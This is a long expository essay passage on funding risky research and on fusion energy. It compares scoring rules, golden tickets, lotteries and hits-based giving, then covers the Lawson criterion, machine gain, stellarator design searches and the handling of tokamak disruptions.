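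Ranking by the lowest score gives each reviewer something close to a veto. This suits an exclusion strategy, because a flaw that only one reviewer sees can keep a project from being funded. Ranking by the highest score suits a search, because one reviewer's strong support can be enough to fund a proposal. Ranking by the mean is a compromise, but it puts unusual proposals at a disadvantage. Even with a perfect score from one reviewer, C would need five more points from its two critics to tie with B.

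According to *Choose Your Moments*, a study of peer review and scientific risk-taking, funding agencies typically use a simple average of reviewers' scores, and novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. Individual reviewers may also lean towards excluding failures when they score a proposal. In an experiment with mock reviews, *Peer review* (2022) found that a proposal's risks predicted its score more strongly than its strengths did.

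A funder can also judge projects as a set and choose a portfolio. She might pick B because it is likely to work and C because it might be outstanding. Buchanan's *In search of the black swans* describes a similar approach to investment from the writer Nassim Taleb, who would put much of the money somewhere very safe and a small share into bets with enormous possible gains. The funder can also consider whether projects would fail together. Ten projects with a 10% chance each have a 65% chance of producing at least one success if they are independent, but only a 10% chance if they all depend on the same hypothesis. Reviewers who score proposals one at a time cannot take this into account.

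### Does a lone champion know something?

The case for backing C depends on why the reviewers disagree. If the reviewer who gave it a 10 understands the idea best, averaging her score with the others discards useful information. But if the scores are mostly noise, a funder who backs C because of that 10 is rewarding luck.

Some funders let a reviewer use a "golden ticket" to guarantee money for one proposal they champion, even if everyone else on the panel would reject it. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has run a scheme like this since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. Good Science Project's *High-Risk, High-Reward Research* recommends experimenting with golden tickets and with funding proposals that receive both very high and very low scores.

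Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested the reasoning behind these ideas on 10,625 papers that a large machine-learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang supposed that the conference could accept 10% more papers each year, and compared several rules for choosing the extra papers. The outcome was each paper's citation percentile, its rank by citations over two years among papers submitted in the same year.

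| Rule for choosing rejected papers | Average gain over a lottery (percentile points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mean score | 6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | 5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement (variance of scores) | 1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Strongest lone support | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Choosing papers by lone support, which is the gap between a paper's two highest scores adjusted for its mean score and number of reviewers, did no better than a lottery. Choosing by the highest single score worked nearly as well as choosing by the mean, but apparently only because papers with a high top score also tend to have a high mean. The gain disappeared once Wang adjusted for the mean. Wang also compared 698 pairs of rejected papers with the same mean score, in which only one paper had a reviewer who rated it good enough to accept. The two groups' later citations were almost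 equal.

This is fairly good evidence that a lone enthusiast doesn't identify better papers on average. It is much weaker evidence about rare successes, as Wang acknowledges. A percentile hides most of the difference between a good paper and a historic one, since a paper with ten times the citations of one at the 99th percentile can rank at most one point higher. The conference's reviewers might also have chosen more carefully if they had been using a scarce ticket. Wang could trace citations for only about 70% of the rejected papers.

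Other funders use chance to protect unusual proposals. The Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research* describes an Austrian programme that has run since 2019. A board removes implausible proposals, a jury selects those worth funding, and a partial lottery decides among them. The first two steps exclude weak proposals, but a proposal that passes them can be funded without being everyone's favourite.

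A lottery also makes a fair experiment possible, because winners and losers differ only by chance. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues used a funding lottery in New Zealand to compare funded and unfunded researchers. Their sample of 88 people, followed for an average of 3.8 years, was far too small to measure rare successes. If funding doubled a researcher's chance of a breakthrough from 1% to 2%, a trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

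### Scientists who could afford to fail

A funder who backs 100 independent long shots, each with a 2% chance of success, has an 87% chance of at least one success. A scientist who has time for only five such projects in her career has about a 10% chance. Even if the funder wants long shots, the scientist has good reason to avoid them unless she can keep her job and laboratory when they fail.

The geneticist Mario Capecchi took that gamble. In 1980 he asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway. By his own account, failure would have abruptly ended his NIH funding. The method worked within four years, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel prize for it.

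Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* and ask whether more scientists would take such risks if failure had milder consequences. They compared two ways of funding American biologists. An NIH grant paid for a specific project, typically for three to five years, and was unlikely to be renewed if the project failed. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funded people rather than specific projects and let them change direction. Their first appointments usually lasted five years, the first review was lenient, and anyone the institute dropped got two more years of funding.

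Azoulay and colleagues studied 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. Their control group was 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but depended mainly on grants such as the NIH's. They left out 49 people who had no good match in the other group, gave more weight to the controls who most resembled the HHMI investigators, and compared how each group's output changed after the appointments.

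| Outcome | Estimated effect of HHMI appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Papers among the most cited 5% | +55% |
| Papers among the most cited 1% | about +96% |
| Flops (papers cited less than any the scientist had written before) | +35% |

The investigators also wrote more papers that beat their previous best. The two groups performed similarly for about three years and began to diverge only after four or five, so a funder who evaluated the programme after three years would probably have called it useless.

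Azoulay and colleagues took the flops as a sign that HHMI investigators made riskier bets, but scientists who publish 39% more papers would be expected to have roughly 39% more flops even if they took no extra risk. (The figures for papers and flops come from different calculations, so this comparison is rough.) The change in subject matter is better evidence of exploration. HHMI investigators' later papers shared about 10% fewer keywords with their earlier ones than the controls' did. The near-doubling of top papers is also much more than the extra volume can explain.

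The larger doubt is whether HHMI made these scientists better or simply chose better ones. HHMI did not appoint them at random. The blog Nintil points out that HHMI investigators had about 2.3 times as many top-1% papers as the controls before they were appointed. By the end of the study they had about 2.65 times as many, so most of the raw gap was there from the start. Azoulay and colleagues could adjust only for differences that they could measure or that stayed constant, and the juries may have recognised promise that publication records don't show. HHMI investigators also had more money, and produced no more papers per dollar. The study makes it plausible that tolerating failure produces more outstanding work among elite scientists, but the 96% is probably a poor guide to what an ordinary agency would gain by copying HHMI.

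Later research supports the other half of the argument, that ordinary grants discourage risk. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined more than 100,000 cycles of the NIH's main research grant between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways, including how far a scientist had moved from her previous work. By every measure, the NIH renewed riskier grants markedly less often, even after controlling for differences between investigators, institutions and grants. The gap was largest for new investigators. Some of those refusals may have been right, since risky projects fail more often, but they still give a young scientist who wants to keep her laboratory open a reason to avoid risk.

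*The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) reports a similar result for the European Research Council, Europe's main funder of individual scientists. A study of the council's grants found that the selection process penalised high-risk research. Early-career scientists who won a grant then took more risks than unsuccessful applicants, but established scientists who won one didn't.

### Do citations repay the risk?

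In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) asked whether risky research receives enough citations to make up for its failures. They built a map of biomedical chemistry from about 6.5 million abstracts, linking two chemicals whenever they appeared in the same article. A "repeat" project covers only known links, a "new" project links known chemicals for the first time, and a "jump" introduces a chemical nobody has studied before.

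Between 1983 and 2008, about 86% of the links in published articles were already known. Over the same period, the number of possible new links grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known links, but scientists hardly changed how often they explored new ones.

The expected citations from a project are its chance of getting published, p, multiplied by the average citations of published projects of its kind. A jump therefore matches a repeat when

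p(jump) × 12.90 = p(repeat) × 8.38.

If 80% of repeat projects lead to a publication, the other kinds need these success rates to do as well:

| Kind of project | Average citations if published | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 8.38 | 80% |
| New | 11.00 | 61% |
| Jump | 12.90 | 52% |

Foster and colleagues thought it unlikely that jumps succeed so often, and concluded that a scientist who wants citations should usually choose repeats. If only 30% of jumps led to a publication, a jump would average 3.9 citations and a repeat 6.7. But they couldn't observe the real failure rate, because failed projects leave no abstract. Their conclusion therefore combines measured rewards with a reasonable guess about risk.

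They then looked at winners of 137 scientific prizes, whose articles introduced new chemicals and new links more often than other scientists' did. They suggest that scientists sometimes gamble in the hope of such recognition. We can't tell from the winners whether the gamble is wise, because scientists who made the same bets and lost aren't on the list. Average citations also measure what a project is worth to a scientist's career. Society might still want more jumps, because everyone can use a great discovery, while a failed attempt mostly hurts the scientist who made it.

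### Should science bother to filter out bad work?

The writer Adam Mastroianni argues in his newsletter, Experimental History, that science mostly shouldn't try to exclude bad work, because progress depends on the best work and bad work hardly matters in the long run. Chemists gave up phlogiston and physicists gave up the ether, and neither error does any harm today. He says scientists spend about 15,000 years of combined effort on peer review every year. Filters like this remove some bad work but also some of the best, because reviewers are less likely to approve novel, risky or interdisciplinary ideas. He thinks large projects to repeat published studies are equally misguided, since most studies don't matter whether they are right or wrong.

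He gives several reasons why scientists filter anyway. They compete so fiercely for jobs and grants that one hostile reviewer can end a career, which makes safe ideas attractive. They also resent colleagues who gain status through poor work. And people are annoyed by terrible studies that get published but don't notice the brilliant ones that never got funded.

Mastroianni quotes Nobel laureates who doubt that they could do their prize-winning work today as evidence against filters. Peter Higgs, for example, said no university would hire him now because he wouldn't seem productive enough. Mastroianni also says that science has become less disruptive since 1956, while US government spending on it has risen about tenfold. Neither point is strong evidence. The laureates can't know what would have happened to them, and science could have become less disruptive for many other reasons, including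 that the easy discoveries were made first. Mastroianni rejects that explanation, but the trend alone can't show whether he is right.

A more serious objection from his readers is that people act on published research long before the long run arrives. One commenter on Experimental History cited Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent paper linking vaccination to autism, which frightened parents away from vaccines. The commenter suggested that funding science is mostly a strong-link problem, in which the best work matters most, while publishing it is a weak-link one. Another reader's friend, a doctor, complains that hundreds of papers on some very common drugs still leave large uncertainties about them. Such doctors need a higher average standard of evidence.

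The distinction between funding research and relying on it is sound, because a doctor can't safely prescribe a drug based on a useless study, even though a funder can afford a dozen such studies.

Mastroianni also goes too far in dismissing replication. A search needs a reliable check, and repeating a study is one of the few checks science has. It makes sense to repeat the studies that doctors, officials or other scientists are about to rely on, but not most others.

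### Hits-based giving

In 2016 the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made a similar case about charity. It compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths with one that had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and would otherwise achieve nothing. Both would prevent 500 deaths on average, so it considered them equally good. It was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail, and suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of the good that philanthropy does.

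The post's main examples were the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill. From such cases, the funder concluded that selection rules that would have discouraged the biggest successes are bad for finding more. It therefore didn't require strong evidence, expert agreement or a high chance of success. It also worried that staff who had to justify every grant in public would avoid good ideas that were hard to explain.

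Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of the policy, is more cautious. It says the funder's estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, which can be a practical reason to prefer safer grants. This error especially affects long shots. If the 10% chance is really 2%, the second grant prevents 100 deaths on average instead of 500. Staff now forecast each grant's chances and check the forecasts later. They also ask how much damage a misguided project could do and look for grants whose worst case is acceptable, so the policy includes some exclusion of rare failures.

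### When failure proves nothing

Famous successes make bold bets look better than they are, because people forget the failures. Suppose that each bet costs $1 million and a success is worth $100 million. The bets pay off if more than 1 in 100 succeeds, but three famous successes could have come from 30 bets or from 3,000. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this possible bias in a footnote, and replied that its examples didn't come from a huge pool of philanthropists. That reduces the concern, but we would need to count the failures to know whether the bets paid off.

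Stories of rejected genius have the same weakness, because no one has compiled a comparable list of ideas that deserved rejection, which are presumably much more numerous. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Institute for High-Reward Research* tells several of these stories, including that of Katalin Karikó, who couldn't get NIH money for work that later contributed to Covid vaccines. It proposes a new agency to fund ideas that other agencies have turned down. It acknowledges that the agency would also fund some work that reviewers had been right to reject.

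The label "high risk" can also protect poor proposals, since good long shots and hopeless projects both usually fail. If each project in a programme has a 5% chance of success, there is a 36% chance that 20 of them will all fail. About 60 projects would have to fail before the funder had strong evidence that the true rate was lower. The proposal for the new agency suggests measuring early success by how often researchers report that they are tackling a hard question and haven't yet found the answer. This measure would encourage honesty, but people with a hopeless idea could score very well on it.

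*How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) examined US grants for education research and found that a proposal's novelty had only a weak and uneven influence on how much the funding helped. A funder who wants long shots still has to judge a proposal's quality by asking how large a success would be, why the idea might work, and what early result would show that it won't.

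### What exclusion rewards

Trying to exclude rare failures also distorts people's choices. Managers like to measure progress, so a team may concentrate on the failure modes that are easiest to list and count. Suppose a system has 100 known failure modes. Ninety are easy to fix and make up 10% of the risk, while the other ten are hard to fix and make up 90%. A team that fixes the easy ones can report that it is 90% finished after removing only a tenth of the risk. Failure modes that nobody has listed don't appear in the report.

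Preventing a failure also earns little credit because, unlike finding a drug, it produces no visible result. If engineers cut the yearly chance of an accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the chance of ten years without an accident rises from 90% to 99%. Their manager will most likely see a clean record whether or not they did the work, and when money is short she may decide that the danger was never serious.

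Managers can partly correct this by planting known faults and counting how many the team finds, or by paying outsiders to break the system. The payment has to depend on how serious each fault is, or the outsiders will also look for faults that are easy to find.

Fear of blame, by contrast, leads officials to exclude too many projects. An official may lose her job for approving a harmful project but rarely suffers for rejecting a valuable one, because nobody sees what it would have achieved. Asking for one more test is usually the safest decision for her, even when a failure would do little harm and the researchers could easily try again.

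## How does fusion research use both strategies?

A fusion reactor would produce heat by joining light atomic nuclei. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. A deuterium nucleus and a tritium nucleus fuse into a helium nucleus and a fast neutron, which carries 80% of the energy released. Nuclei repel one another, so in practice the fuel has to be hotter than about 100 million degrees. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from the nuclei. Researchers have spent about 70 years searching for a machine that keeps a plasma hot enough for long enough, at a price that electricity customers would pay. Whoever finds one must then show that it can run for decades without damaging itself too often, which is an exclusion problem.

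### A target for the search

The search has had a numerical target almost from the start. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson calculated how hot, how dense and how well insulated a plasma must be to release more energy than it takes to heat. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) retraces and extends his calculation.

Let n be the number of nuclei per cubic metre and T the temperature in kiloelectronvolts (1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees). Let τ be the energy confinement time, which is how long the plasma would take to leak as much heat as it contains. The helium nuclei stay in the plasma and heat it. Each fusion needs two nuclei to meet, so this heating grows with the square of the density:

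helium heating per cubic metre = ¼ n² R E,

where R measures how readily the nuclei fuse at temperature T and E is the energy of one helium nucleus. The plasma contains heat of 3nT per cubic metre, so it leaks 3nT/τ. It keeps itself hot if the heating is at least as large as the leak. Rearranging, and multiplying both sides by T, gives

n × T × τ ≥ 12T² / (R E).

The left-hand side is the triple product. Radiation from the plasma raises the requirement slightly. For deuterium and tritium, the minimum is 2.9 × 10²¹ keV seconds per cubic metre, at 14 keV, or about 160 million degrees. A plasma that reaches it needs no outside heating, which physicists call ignition. A plasma needs only about a sixth of that, 4.6 × 10²⁰, to release as much fusion energy as it absorbs from outside.

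Machines can reach the target with very different combinations of density and time. At 14 keV, a magnetic machine with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, far less dense than air, has to hold its heat for about two seconds. A laser can compress the fuel so much that less than a billionth of a second is enough.

The triple product is a convenient check on progress, but it can mislead. Density and confinement time can make up for each other, but not for a low temperature. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) reports that MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, exceeded a triple product of 10²¹. At only 2.6 keV, the fuel was too cold to break even, although the triple product looked more than high enough. Judging a fusion company by its triple product therefore requires knowing the temperature as well.

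### From energy gain to electricity

Physicists usually measure success by the gain, Q, which is the fusion energy divided by the heating energy that reaches the plasma or the fuel target. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, was the first machine to exceed a gain of 1. Its 192 beams heat the inside of a small metal can, which gives off X-rays that crush a pellet of fuel. In December 2022 the team delivered 2.05 megajoules (MJ) of laser light and got 3.15 MJ of fusion energy, a gain of about 1.5.

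NIF's best result came on 7 April 2025, when 2.08 MJ of laser light produced 8.6 MJ, a gain of 4.13. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs the facility, the team was retesting a target design that had earlier produced about 5 MJ. The laboratory attributes the improvement to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser energy, so one mediocre shot is weak evidence against a design.

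NIF has not produced net electricity. Its lasers draw roughly 300 MJ from the grid for each shot. A power station with the usual efficiency of about a third would generate less than 4 MJ of electricity from all the heat of the record shot.

The gain that a plant needs depends on how efficiently it heats the fuel. If a plant turns a share a of its heat into electricity, and a share b of the electricity that it feeds back reaches the fuel as heating, then

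net electricity / electricity fed back = a × b × (Q + 1) − 1.

The table sets *a* at one third and assumes that *b* is 50% for a magnetic machine and 10% for a laser much more efficient than NIF's.

| Gain | Magnetic plant | Laser plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.67 | −0.93 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.80 |
| 10 | 0.83 | −0.63 |
| 20 | 2.5 | −0.30 |
| 100 | 15.8 | 2.4 |

On these assumptions, a magnetic plant with a gain of 5 would generate only enough electricity to power its own heating. Wurzel and Hsu suggest that a practical plant will probably need a gain of at least 20 with magnets, or at least 100 with lasers.

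A laser plant would also have to fire much more often than NIF does. At a gain of 100, with 2 MJ of laser light per shot, it would need five shots a second to produce a billion watts of heat. NIF had exceeded a gain of 1 in only eight shots by May 2025.

### The candidates

Fusion machines differ mainly in how they hold the plasma. A tokamak has a doughnut-shaped chamber, and its magnetic field comes partly from outside coils and partly from a large electric current in the plasma. A stellarator is also a ring, but its twisted coils produce nearly all of the field. In magnetised-target fusion, engineers crush a magnetised plasma with a moving wall. A Z-pinch squeezes a thin column of plasma by running a current along it. A field-reversed configuration is a compact plasma whose own currents help to hold it together.

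Wurzel and Hsu's two papers give these results for some of the main approaches:

| Approach | Machine | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Laser, using X-rays | NIF | Gain of 4.13 |
| Laser, directly on the pellet | OMEGA (University of Rochester) | Gain of 0.02 |
| Tokamak | JET (Britain) | Gain of 0.64 in 1997; a record 69 MJ for a tokamak in 2023, at a gain of 0.37 |
| Compact ("spherical") tokamak | ST40 (Tokamak Energy) | Triple product about 1/460 of that needed for ignition |
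| Z-pinch | FuZE (Zap Energy) | Electrons at 28 million degrees, with heat held for about a microsecond |
| Field-reversed configuration | C-2W (TAE Technologies) | Electrons at about 12 million degrees |
| Magnetised target | PCS (General Fusion) | Nuclei at about 7 million degrees |

A poor result can still show researchers what to change. In General Fusion's best test, compression raised the density of the plasma nearly 200-fold but hardly raised its temperature. The compression took 139 microseconds, while the electrons lost their heat in about 50. To heat the plasma more, the company would have to compress it faster or insulate it better.

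One economically successful design would be enough, because builders could copy it wherever people need electricity, and the only loss from the failed concepts would be the cost of developing them. A second success would still help if the first needed scarce materials or suited only very large plants. Wurzel and Hsu noted in 2021 that most private fusion companies had picked concepts with weaker results than the tokamak or the laser, because they expected those concepts to lead to cheaper or more acceptable plants. The value of a single success may explain this choice. Like a research director who tries a long shot first, the companies accepted a lower chance of success in return for a larger payoff.

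SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is assembling in Massachusetts, is the private machine closest to testing a high gain. CFS designed it for a gain above 10, and in August Shankland (2026) wrote in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* that it would start operating "in coming months". Shankland works for CFS, so his confidence isn't independent evidence, but he describes a sensible order of work. Outside physicists mainly doubted that CFS could build the powerful superconducting magnets. CFS built a large prototype magnet first, and its success in 2021 led to a $1.8 billion funding round. If the prototype had failed, investors could have stopped before paying for the rest of the machine.

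Governments are building larger or similar machines. ITER, an international tokamak in France, is designed to reach a gain of 10. In 2024 its managers scheduled the start of research for 2034 and the first use of deuterium and tritium for 2039. China is building BEST, which Rimini (2026) lists among the tokamaks meant to explore gains of 5 or more. Germany's Wendelstein 7-X, the most advanced stellarator, has been running since 2015. Brunton (2026) reports in *National Ignition Facility Update* that damage to NIF's optics had forced a temporary limit on laser energy by February 2026. In April the US government approved a more powerful laser there, though the agency responsible says its purpose is to maintain the country's nuclear weapons (NNSA 2026).

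### Searching for a stellarator on a computer

Stellarators can take an enormous number of shapes, most of which would hold a plasma badly. A tokamak has the same shape all the way around its ring, which helps keep fast particles in. Stellarators lack this symmetry, so particles drifted into the wall, and for decades this seemed to rule the design out.

The solution came from the physicist Allen Boozer, who about 45 years ago found a coordinate system in which a particle's drift depends only on the strength of the magnetic field and not on its direction. If the field strength is symmetric in these coordinates, the machine confines particles as a symmetric machine would, whatever its shape. Designers call this property quasisymmetry and can search for it by computer.

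Calculating the whole magnetic field of each candidate design is slow. *Mapping the space of quasisymmetric stellarators using optimized near-axis expansion* (Landreman, 2022) used equations that are accurate only near the centre line of the plasma. This cut the computing time to about one second per design, so a single processor could produce the paper's 500,000 optimised designs in less than six days. The optimiser might have chosen shapes for which the approximation was wrong, so Landreman made it look for shapes in which the equations stayed accurate over the largest volume.

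The good designs lay in continuous bands, so later searches can start there. The usual method adjusts one design at a time to reduce its asymmetry. *Constructing the space of quasisymmetric stellarators* (2022) warns that this method can miss many valuable designs and gives little insight into why a design works.

A good field is useless if nobody can build coils to produce it. *Direct stellarator coil design using global optimization* (2023) therefore searched coil designs directly and collected about 200,000 of them, which show how much accuracy a designer gives up by shortening the coils. Giuliani, Rodríguez and Spivak (2024) extended the collection to almost 370,000 in *A comprehensive exploration of quasisymmetric stellarators and their coil sets*. Rodríguez and Plunk (2026), in *Near-axis quasi-isodynamic database*, built a database of more than 800,000 designs from a related family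 that uses a different property of the field to keep particles in. They scored each design on several measures, including how fast it would leak heat.

The candidates in these databases have passed only a first screen, which takes little computation and describes the magnetic field without plasma. An engineer would still have to check how the plasma changes the field, how accurately a factory must place the coils, and whether there is room for shielding. The searches have found many promising shapes, and most of the effort now lies in finding out which of them would make a good machine.

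### How a tokamak loses its plasma

A research tokamak can succeed with one good pulse, but a power plant has to work on nearly every pulse for decades. Tokamak designers worry most about disruptions, which are sudden losses of the plasma. *Prospects for Disruption Handling in a Commercial Tokamak Fusion Reactor* (Eidietis, 2021) divides disruptions into three stages.

The first is the thermal quench, in which an instability breaks up the magnetic surfaces that hold the heat in, and the heat flows to the wall within milliseconds. Much of it lands on the divertor, the part of the wall that normally takes the plasma's exhaust, and erodes or melts the surface.

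In the second stage, the current quench, the plasma's electric current collapses because cold plasma conducts poorly. The changing magnetic field drives currents through the surrounding metal, and some of the plasma's current flows into the wall. The machine's magnetic field pushes on these currents hard enough to bend components.

The collapse also produces a voltage around the ring. In a plasma, an electron meets less friction the faster it moves, so the voltage can accelerate the fastest electrons almost to the speed of light. These runaway electrons knock others up to speed, and the avalanche can form a beam. A beam that strikes the wall can melt it and cause water leaks. Sweeney's *ARC Disruption Physics and Strategy* reports calculated melt depths of millimetres for ARC, the power plant that CFS hopes to build after SPARC.

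Many events can start a disruption. Impurities may build up and cool the plasma, its position control may fail, a piece of the wall may fall in, or an operator may make a mistake. In a fault tree, an OR gate would join these causes, so engineers who eliminate one still have to deal with the others.

Disruptions are common on existing machines. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) cites a survey of JET's records that found them in roughly 3–4% of routine pulses and more often under demanding conditions. *PHAD*, a study that tested a prediction method on JET data, calls their frequency near reactor conditions alarming.

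### How many disruptions are too many?

The tolerable rate depends on the purpose of the machine and how much energy its plasma stores. Eidietis compares three cases:

| Machine | Can it accept disruptions? | Can it accept an early controlled shutdown? | Does it need a system to soften disruptions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical research tokamak | Yes | Yes | No |
| ITER | No | Yes | Yes |
| Commercial plant | No | No, unless stored heat keeps the power flowing | Yes |

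According to *Progress in Disruption Prevention for ITER*, by Strait, Barr and colleagues, ITER at full power must limit disruptions to 1% of pulses, and its protective system must soften 95–99% of those. ITER may survive only one or two severe unsoftened disruptions in its lifetime, so they expect the tolerance for these to fall to about 1 in 10,000 pulses. With 1% of pulses disrupting, the system would have to soften 99% of disruptions to meet that limit, since softening 95% would leave an unsoftened disruption in 1 pulse in 2,000.

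A power plant running half-hour pulses back to back would complete about 17,500 a year, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 pulses would mean almost two unmitigated disruptions every year.

According to *ARC disruption physics and strategy* (Sweeney, Riccardo and colleagues, 2026), CFS aims for no disruptions in ARC but accepts that some will happen. It is designing the plant to withstand one softened disruption a day and restart within tens of seconds, without interrupting the power supply. Unsoftened disruptions "must be rare", and CFS expects experience with SPARC to show how rare.

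That leaves little room for error in the protective system. If a plant had one disruption a day and the system worked 99% of the time, it would still have about 3.7 unsoftened disruptions a year. To limit them to one in ten years, the system would have to work in all but 1 of 3,650 cases. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 11,000 successes in a row to demonstrate this, which would take 30 years at one a day. They will therefore have to make disruptions much less frequent as well, or design walls that survive the unsoftened ones.

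### Avoiding disruptions and softening them

Operators start with a plasma that should be stable, and a control system keeps it away from known limits. In one experiment that Eidietis describes, a neural network estimated how close a tall, narrow plasma was to becoming impossible to control vertically. When the margin became too small, the system made the plasma rounder. If an instability begins anyway, operators may be able to suppress it, for example by aiming microwaves where the magnetic surfaces have started to break up. After that, they can shut the plasma down in a controlled way, which takes about a minute on ITER.

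When a disruption is unavoidable, operators try to limit the damage. ITER will fire frozen pellets at the plasma and shatter them on the way in, so that the fragments mix with the plasma and radiate its heat evenly over the wall. To do this in time, the system has to detect the coming disruption about 30 milliseconds in advance.

The three stages of a disruption need different pellets. In the first, a large amount of heavy material is best for radiating the heat. In the second, a moderate amount of lighter material is better, because the current drives damaging currents through the surrounding metal if it dies too quickly, and more of it flows into the wall if it dies too slowly. In the third, stopping runaway electrons may take far more material than either of the others, and Eidietis considers these electrons the hardest part of the problem. In more recent experiments with promising results,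 injected deuterium and a deliberate instability dispersed even high-current beams of them with little heating of the wall.

Every one of these measures depends on a predictor, which can miss a disruption or stop a healthy plasma. Suppose that 1% of pulses would disrupt, and that a predictor catches 95% of those but also stops 5% of healthy pulses. In 10,000 pulses, it prevents 95 damaging disruptions and causes 495 needless shutdowns. It saves money if the damage from a disruption costs more than about five times as much as a needless shutdown. *A cost-based criterion for implementing data-driven disruption prediction* (2023) makes a more general version of this comparison and concludes that existing predictors are good enough to reduce operating costs. Even when it saves money, the predictor in this example doesn't exclude damaging disruptions, because it misses five in 10,000 pulses, which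 is five times ITER's eventual tolerance.

Training the predictors is also a problem. Strait and colleagues report that some predictors perform well on a new machine after training on a few tens of disruptions there, but ITER can't risk that many at full power. A predictor trained on one tokamak has sometimes worked badly on another, though adding training data from as few as two pulses on the new machine, one of them disruptive, can improve it a good deal. Operators can collect examples during ITER's early, low-power running, when disruptions do less harm, but the full-power plasma will behave somewhat differently.

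SPARC could do the same for ARC. Sweeney and colleagues predict that the loads from ARC's disruptions will be within a factor of two of SPARC's, so CFS can test its models on the smaller machine. SPARC's results on runaway electrons may apply less well to ARC, because SPARC's small size should help it lose the first fast electrons before they multiply, and a larger machine will hold them longer. *Runaway electron-induced plasma facing component damage in tokamaks* (2025) adds that ARC's walls will become more radioactive, and the gamma rays they emit could produce more runaway electrons.

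### Wear and fuel

Some problems affect every plant that burns deuterium and tritium, however it holds the plasma. Magnetic fields don't deflect the neutrons, so they hit the surrounding structure and make its materials brittle. Commercial Fusion's newsletter article *first wall durability could undermine fusion economics* argues that a plant can't supply steady power if its most important parts wear out every 12 to 18 months, unless crews can replace them quickly. If the parts last a year and replacing them takes four months, the plant will produce power at most 75% of the time.

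The other shared problem is tritium, which decays with a half-life of about 12 years, so almost none exists in nature. A plant that produces 1.1 billion watts of fusion power, as CFS plans for ARC, would burn about 60 kilograms in a full year of operation, and civilian stocks amount to a few tens of kilograms. The plant must therefore make its own tritium, and even a slight shortfall would eventually leave it without fuel. It does this by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which yields tritium when neutrons strike it. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, but some neutrons escape or hit something else, so the plant also needs a material such as beryllium or lead that releases extra neutrons.

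### One concept or many?

The main argument for concentrating money on tokamaks is that they have the best results of any magnetic machine and decades of data behind them. Private investors have partly accepted this argument. *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* (Proctor, 2026) reported in July that the company had raised that sum to work towards a commercial plant. Another argument is that tokamaks are expensive and a partly built one produces no plasma.

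In *Constraints on the magnetic field evolution in tokamak power plants*, Boozer (2025) argues that the high-gain milestone makes tokamaks look better than they are. A tokamak experiment could succeed by igniting its fuel in a ten-second pulse, even if the plasma then disrupted. A power plant has to keep its current in a safe distribution, and in his view operators have little control over that distribution once fusion provides most of the heat. He also calculates that each pulse can last only tens of minutes. A stellarator avoids these difficulties because its coils set the magnetic field, and he thinks it has no fundamental problems that tokamaks don't also have. He wants funders to keep supporting a variety of concepts but to allocate money using theory as well as past results.

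Boozer has spent much of his career on stellarators, and other physicists dispute part of his case. A journal rejected an earlier version of the paper, and one reviewer preferred a competing analysis of how to shut down the current safely. Boozer replies that this analysis misapplies a basic law of electromagnetism. In June 2026, CFS published five peer-reviewed papers on ARC with 58 authors, most of them at universities. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) says the papers confirm the key physics for a plant that delivers 400 megawatts continuously. The papers also identify areas where the company needs data from SPARC, including disruptions. SPARC can therefore settle part of the dispute, especially if CFS uses it to test long pulses and shutdowns as well as high gain.

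In the meantime, a funder can ask which problems the candidates share. To use invented odds, a tokamak might have an 80% chance of reaching the necessary gain and a 50% chance of solving disruptions. A stellarator might have a 60% chance of reaching the gain and a 50% chance of being affordable to build. Every candidate also needs solutions for wear and tritium, and there might be a 50% chance that those solutions exist.

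| Programme | Chance of at least one economic plant |
|---|---|
| One tokamak | 20% |
| Two tokamaks | 24% |
| One tokamak and one stellarator | 29% |
| The same pair, with the chance of solving wear and tritium raised to 75% | 44% |

The stellarator has only a 15% chance of success on its own, but it adds more to the overall chance of success than a second tokamak does, because disruptions would make both tokamaks fail. Work on materials and fuel adds the most, since no concept in the table can succeed without it. A single company has little reason to pay for research that would help all its rivals equally, so this work is a good use of public money.

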